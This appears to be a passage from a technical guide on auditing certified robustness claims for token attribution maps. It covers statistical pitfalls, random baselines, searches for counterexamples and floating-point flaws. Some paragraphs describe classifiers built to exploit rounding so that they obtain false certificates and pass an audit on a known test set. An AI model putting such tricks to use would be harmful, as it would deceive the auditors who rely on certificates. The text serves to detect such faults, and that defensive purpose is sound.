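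The samples used to test a label must be separate from those used to guess it, as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Reusing samples would bias the test, though with only two labels doing so can at most double the error rate.

The vendor must fix the number of copies in advance rather than keep sampling until enough tokens pass, unless it uses a method that allows early stopping, such as the confidence sequences in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

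If the 87% is an average over 500 contracts, the 99.9% may apply to each contract separately. The chance that at least one of the 500 labels is false could then be as high as 50%.

### Settings chosen after seeing the results

The vendor might have tried several combinations of masking rate and threshold and reported the best one. If it tried nine combinations, each with 99.9% confidence, the guaranteed confidence for the reported one falls to 99.1%. Drawing fresh copies after choosing the settings restores 99.9% confidence.

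*Certified Circuits* tried three deletion rates and three thresholds for each language task and reported the combination that gave the most accurate circuit. For Greater-Than, it reports one threshold for ordinary test prompts and another for prompts with distracting text. A user would have to choose a threshold before knowing which kind of prompt to expect. The choice probably made little difference, since the accuracy curves at radii of 42, 50 and 59 were nearly identical. Anani's group chose their threshold of 0.75 after seeing that it located objects better than 0.60, so their localisation scores may be slightly too high.

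Kaulen and colleagues found that in most papers on certified training, the researchers don't disclose what they tuned their settings for, or how. The vendor could report the certified share at several radii, and the classifier's accuracy on masked text at each masking rate, instead of giving one chosen setting.

Choosing the noise separately for each input is a more serious fault. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that the proof compares the original and the changed input under the same noise distribution. If the software picks the best masking rate for each contract, replacing two words could make it pick a different rate. The new map would come from a different smoothed method, which the certificate doesn't cover.

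### What the 87% consists of

Only a tenth of the visible tokens in each copy can be "important", so most certified labels will be "not important". The 87% amounts to 1,740 tokens, all of which could be certified as unimportant. The certified share that Anani's group reports can have the same problem, because it counts both labels together. In some of their examples, every pixel in the final-layer maps of two gradient methods was certified as unimportant, which gives a certified share of 100%.

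A constant explanation also scores 100%, and a random one can as well. Suppose the attribution method ranks the visible tokens at random in every copy. Each token then gets "not important" in about 90% of its votes, or 900 out of 1,000, far more than the 761 required for certification. The random method therefore certifies all 2,000 tokens, compared with the vendor's 87%.

However, the random score certifies none of them as important. If the vendor's 1,740 tokens include 120 certified as important, those 120 are the real result. The number of tokens the random score certifies also depends on the cutoff. If half of the visible tokens counted as important, random votes would split evenly and certify nothing.

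*Certified Circuits* avoids this problem by building its circuits only from components certified as "in". If a discovery algorithm picked 1% of connections at random, nearly every connection would be certified as "out", but the circuit would be empty.

Random baselines have exposed weak measures elsewhere in interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while the trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A vendor should therefore report a measure of faithfulness for the random explanation as well as its certified share.

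### The nearest known failure

The vendor should also search for the smallest change that flips a certified label. If replacing two tokens flips it, the certificate is wrong. If the smallest change found replaces three tokens, the radius is nearly as large as it could be. If it replaces 40, either the certificate is very conservative or the search was weak.

The search has to target the vote over masked copies, because the certificate doesn't cover the attribution method applied to the full contract. It also has to confirm each apparent failure with fresh masked copies, since a close vote can flip by chance. As with certified pixel maps, a token that merely loses its label doesn't count as a failure.

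The gap between certified and measured robustness can be misleading when the two are computed over different inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. But the measured figure covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, while the certified figure covers all inputs and counts errors and abstentions as failures. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of inputs, stays right on 90% of those under attack, and has a certified accuracy of 60%. Subtracting 60% from 90% gives a gap of 30 points, but the classifier is right under attack on only 72% of all inputs, so the gap over all inputs is 12 points. The attacks in that study were also designed against a different model, which tends to make them weaker.

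Both numbers must also use the same unit. One word can consist of several tokens, so replacing a single long word could exceed a radius of two tokens. The problem is worse for audio, where noise can be added to the waveform, to features computed from it or to an embedding. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that all three give valid certificates, but that certificates of different types can't be compared. Even on the waveform, the same radius is a larger relative change for a quiet recording than for a loud one. The paper recommends stating where the noise is added, how the software adjusts the volume and what processing follows.

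### The map on the screen

The vendor's interface might display the ordinary attribution map for the full contract next to the certified percentage. Suppose that map highlights "indemnity", but the word ranks in the top tenth in only 20% of the masked copies in which it is visible. The certified label is then "not important", the opposite of what the map suggests. A reader can check for this by asking for the vote counts and comparing them with the displayed colours.

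### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs behind certificates use real numbers, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-line classifier that exploits this rounding. It subtracts a fixed number a from its input x, adds a back, and checks whether the result still equals x. The answer would always be yes in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it is almost always yes if x is a plus noise and often no if x is noise around another value. For a = 210/255, standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although the majority answer was different at zero, which is 0.82 away.

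They extended the trick to photographs and constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, each of which had a counterexample within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an audit on a known test set. Their fix is to sample noisy images directly as whole brightness steps, so that no rounding occurs when adding the noise. This took almost no extra time if they reused the same noise for all images (9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 on CIFAR-10). The certified radii of the ordinary classifiers they tested hardly changed.

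Masking doesn't have this flaw. Two contracts that differ only in hidden tokens produce exactly the same masked copy.

Certificates that bound the network itself have similar problems. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose correctness had been formally proved for real arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates at these radii:

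| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, it left accuracy at 98.3% but made at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates false. His own certifier, which adds a bound on the rounding error, rejected all the false certificates he had found and, except on CIFAR-10, lost few valid ones.

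The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on particular hardware or software. All the verifiers they tested missed this, including ones based on interval bounds. The same weakness presumably affects solver proofs about circuits and interval bounds on gradients.

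Rounding seems to be a minor concern for honestly trained models. It matters more when the party being audited supplies the model, as the vendor does here.

### Randomness in the attribution method

Some attribution methods, such as RISE, LIME and SHAP, are themselves random. Voráček and Hein point out that smoothing allows this, as long as each output is independent of earlier inputs and outputs. For example, a classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards violates this condition and could get a false certificate.

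The vendor's software should therefore use fresh random numbers for every masked copy. The vote share then averages over both sources of randomness, and the certificate covers that average, not any single run of LIME. Using one fixed seed for every copy is also valid, but the certificate then applies only to that seed. Starting each LIME run from the previous copy's result would not be valid, because the votes would depend on one another. Reusing stored scores, as *Certified Circuits* does, is harmless if the scores involve no randomness.

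### Checks and evidence

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence limits | Formula, number of samples, stopping rule | Approximate limits, or sampling until labels pass |
| Many labels at once | Number of labels and type of correction | Confidence per token presented as confidence for the map |
| Settings | Every setting tried, and when the vendor chose the final one | Best of several runs, or noise that varies with the input |
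| Two kinds of label | Separate counts for "important" and "not important" | High certified share with few important tokens |
| Baselines | The same scores for a constant and a random explanation | A score that needs no information about the model |
| Nearest failure | Smallest change found to flip a certified label, in the same unit | False certificate, or a very conservative one |
| Display | Vote counts beside the displayed map | Uncertified map presented as certified |
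| Arithmetic | Number format, hardware, how the software adds noise | Proof that doesn't cover the deployed code |
| Randomness | Seeds and stored values for each copy | Votes that depend on one another |
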